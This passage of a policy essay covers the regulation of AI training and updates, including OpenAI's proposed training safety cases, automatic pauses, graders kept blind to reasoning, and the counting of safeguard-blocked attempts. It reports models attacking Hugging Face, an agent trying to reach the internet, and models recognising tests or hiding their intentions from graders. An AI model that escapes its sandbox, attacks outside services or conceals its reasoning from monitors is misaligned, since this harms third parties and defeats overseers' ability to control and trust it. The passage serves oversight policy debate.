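| UN rules on automated driving | Safety case, audit and several kinds of test | Monitoring and reporting | A separate rule covers software updates | Adopted in June 2026 |
| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturers certify their own cars | Defect reports, notices and remedies | No permission needed | In force |

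Two of these entries have less legal force than they seem to. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is guidance, so it only recommends what a plan should contain. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may incorporate the UN's global technical regulation into their own laws after its adoption. The regulation has little effect in a country until that country does so.

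A language model that isn't part of a regulated product mostly falls outside this table. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting California's law on the most capable models and the EU's rules for general-purpose ones. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and has to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. A developer that released a version every five hours, as Cursor can, would release about 876 in six months. Most would probably change the model's abilities very little, but somebody would have to check for the ones that changed them more.

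### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety requirements that would apply earlier than any of these rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. The Hugging Face incident made it hard to argue that danger begins only at release.

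OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), gives the fullest account of the procedure. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If engineers later find a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to be ready to pause all affected training immediately.

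A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This might not have prevented the July attack, since staff had let the test continue after an alert in June. The automatic pause helps when nobody is watching, but the rule also has to cover who may decide to continue a run after an alert, and on what evidence.

Some of the guidelines address weaknesses in the tests themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there. Developers should also keep unalterable records of what agents did.

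The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI went further in its November account, which says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company says its internal safety group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

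Zvi thought that fully carrying out the September guidelines would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but he doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. If a barrier stops 999 in 1,000 attempts, attempts are 1,000 times as common as successes, so a developer who counts them learns much sooner that a new version has become more dangerous. If OpenAI had counted attempts, it would have recorded its first incident on 8 May, when an agent tried to reach the internet and failed.

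### Slow approval and self-certification

Requiring approval before every update would also delay repairs. In the earlier fleet of 100 million agents, the example error occurs about ten times a day, so it would occur about 900 more times during a 90-day review of the fix. FDA plans avoid some of this delay by moving the review earlier.

A regulator could also let the developer block an action, restrict a service or return to an approved version immediately and explain afterwards, but require evidence before the developer lifts the restriction or gives the model new powers. This division is imperfect because stopping can also do harm. For example, a taxi that halts safely in a blackout may block a fire engine.

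OpenAI wants binding rules but does not want models to need approval before release. Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called on Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports. The international standards that OpenAI proposed later that month are not meant to create licences, compulsory checks before release or approval of models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law.

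The case against leaving the decision to developers is strongest when a test result threatens a release date. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Its models later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously and recognises a need to move faster.

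David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and objected to the practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in an article summarised in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Robinson's objection is convincing for the errors in the bottom rows of the table, but for a wrong date format, aviation's methods would cost far more than the errors do.

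Outside assessors could check a developer's claims without approving every update. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said in October it was completing contracts with some assessors. The assessors would need access to raw results, including failed tests, and freedom to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

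By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of ability. It suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal left open how to enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The company published its own models' scores, but it had calculated them with internal code, and outsiders could not verify them.
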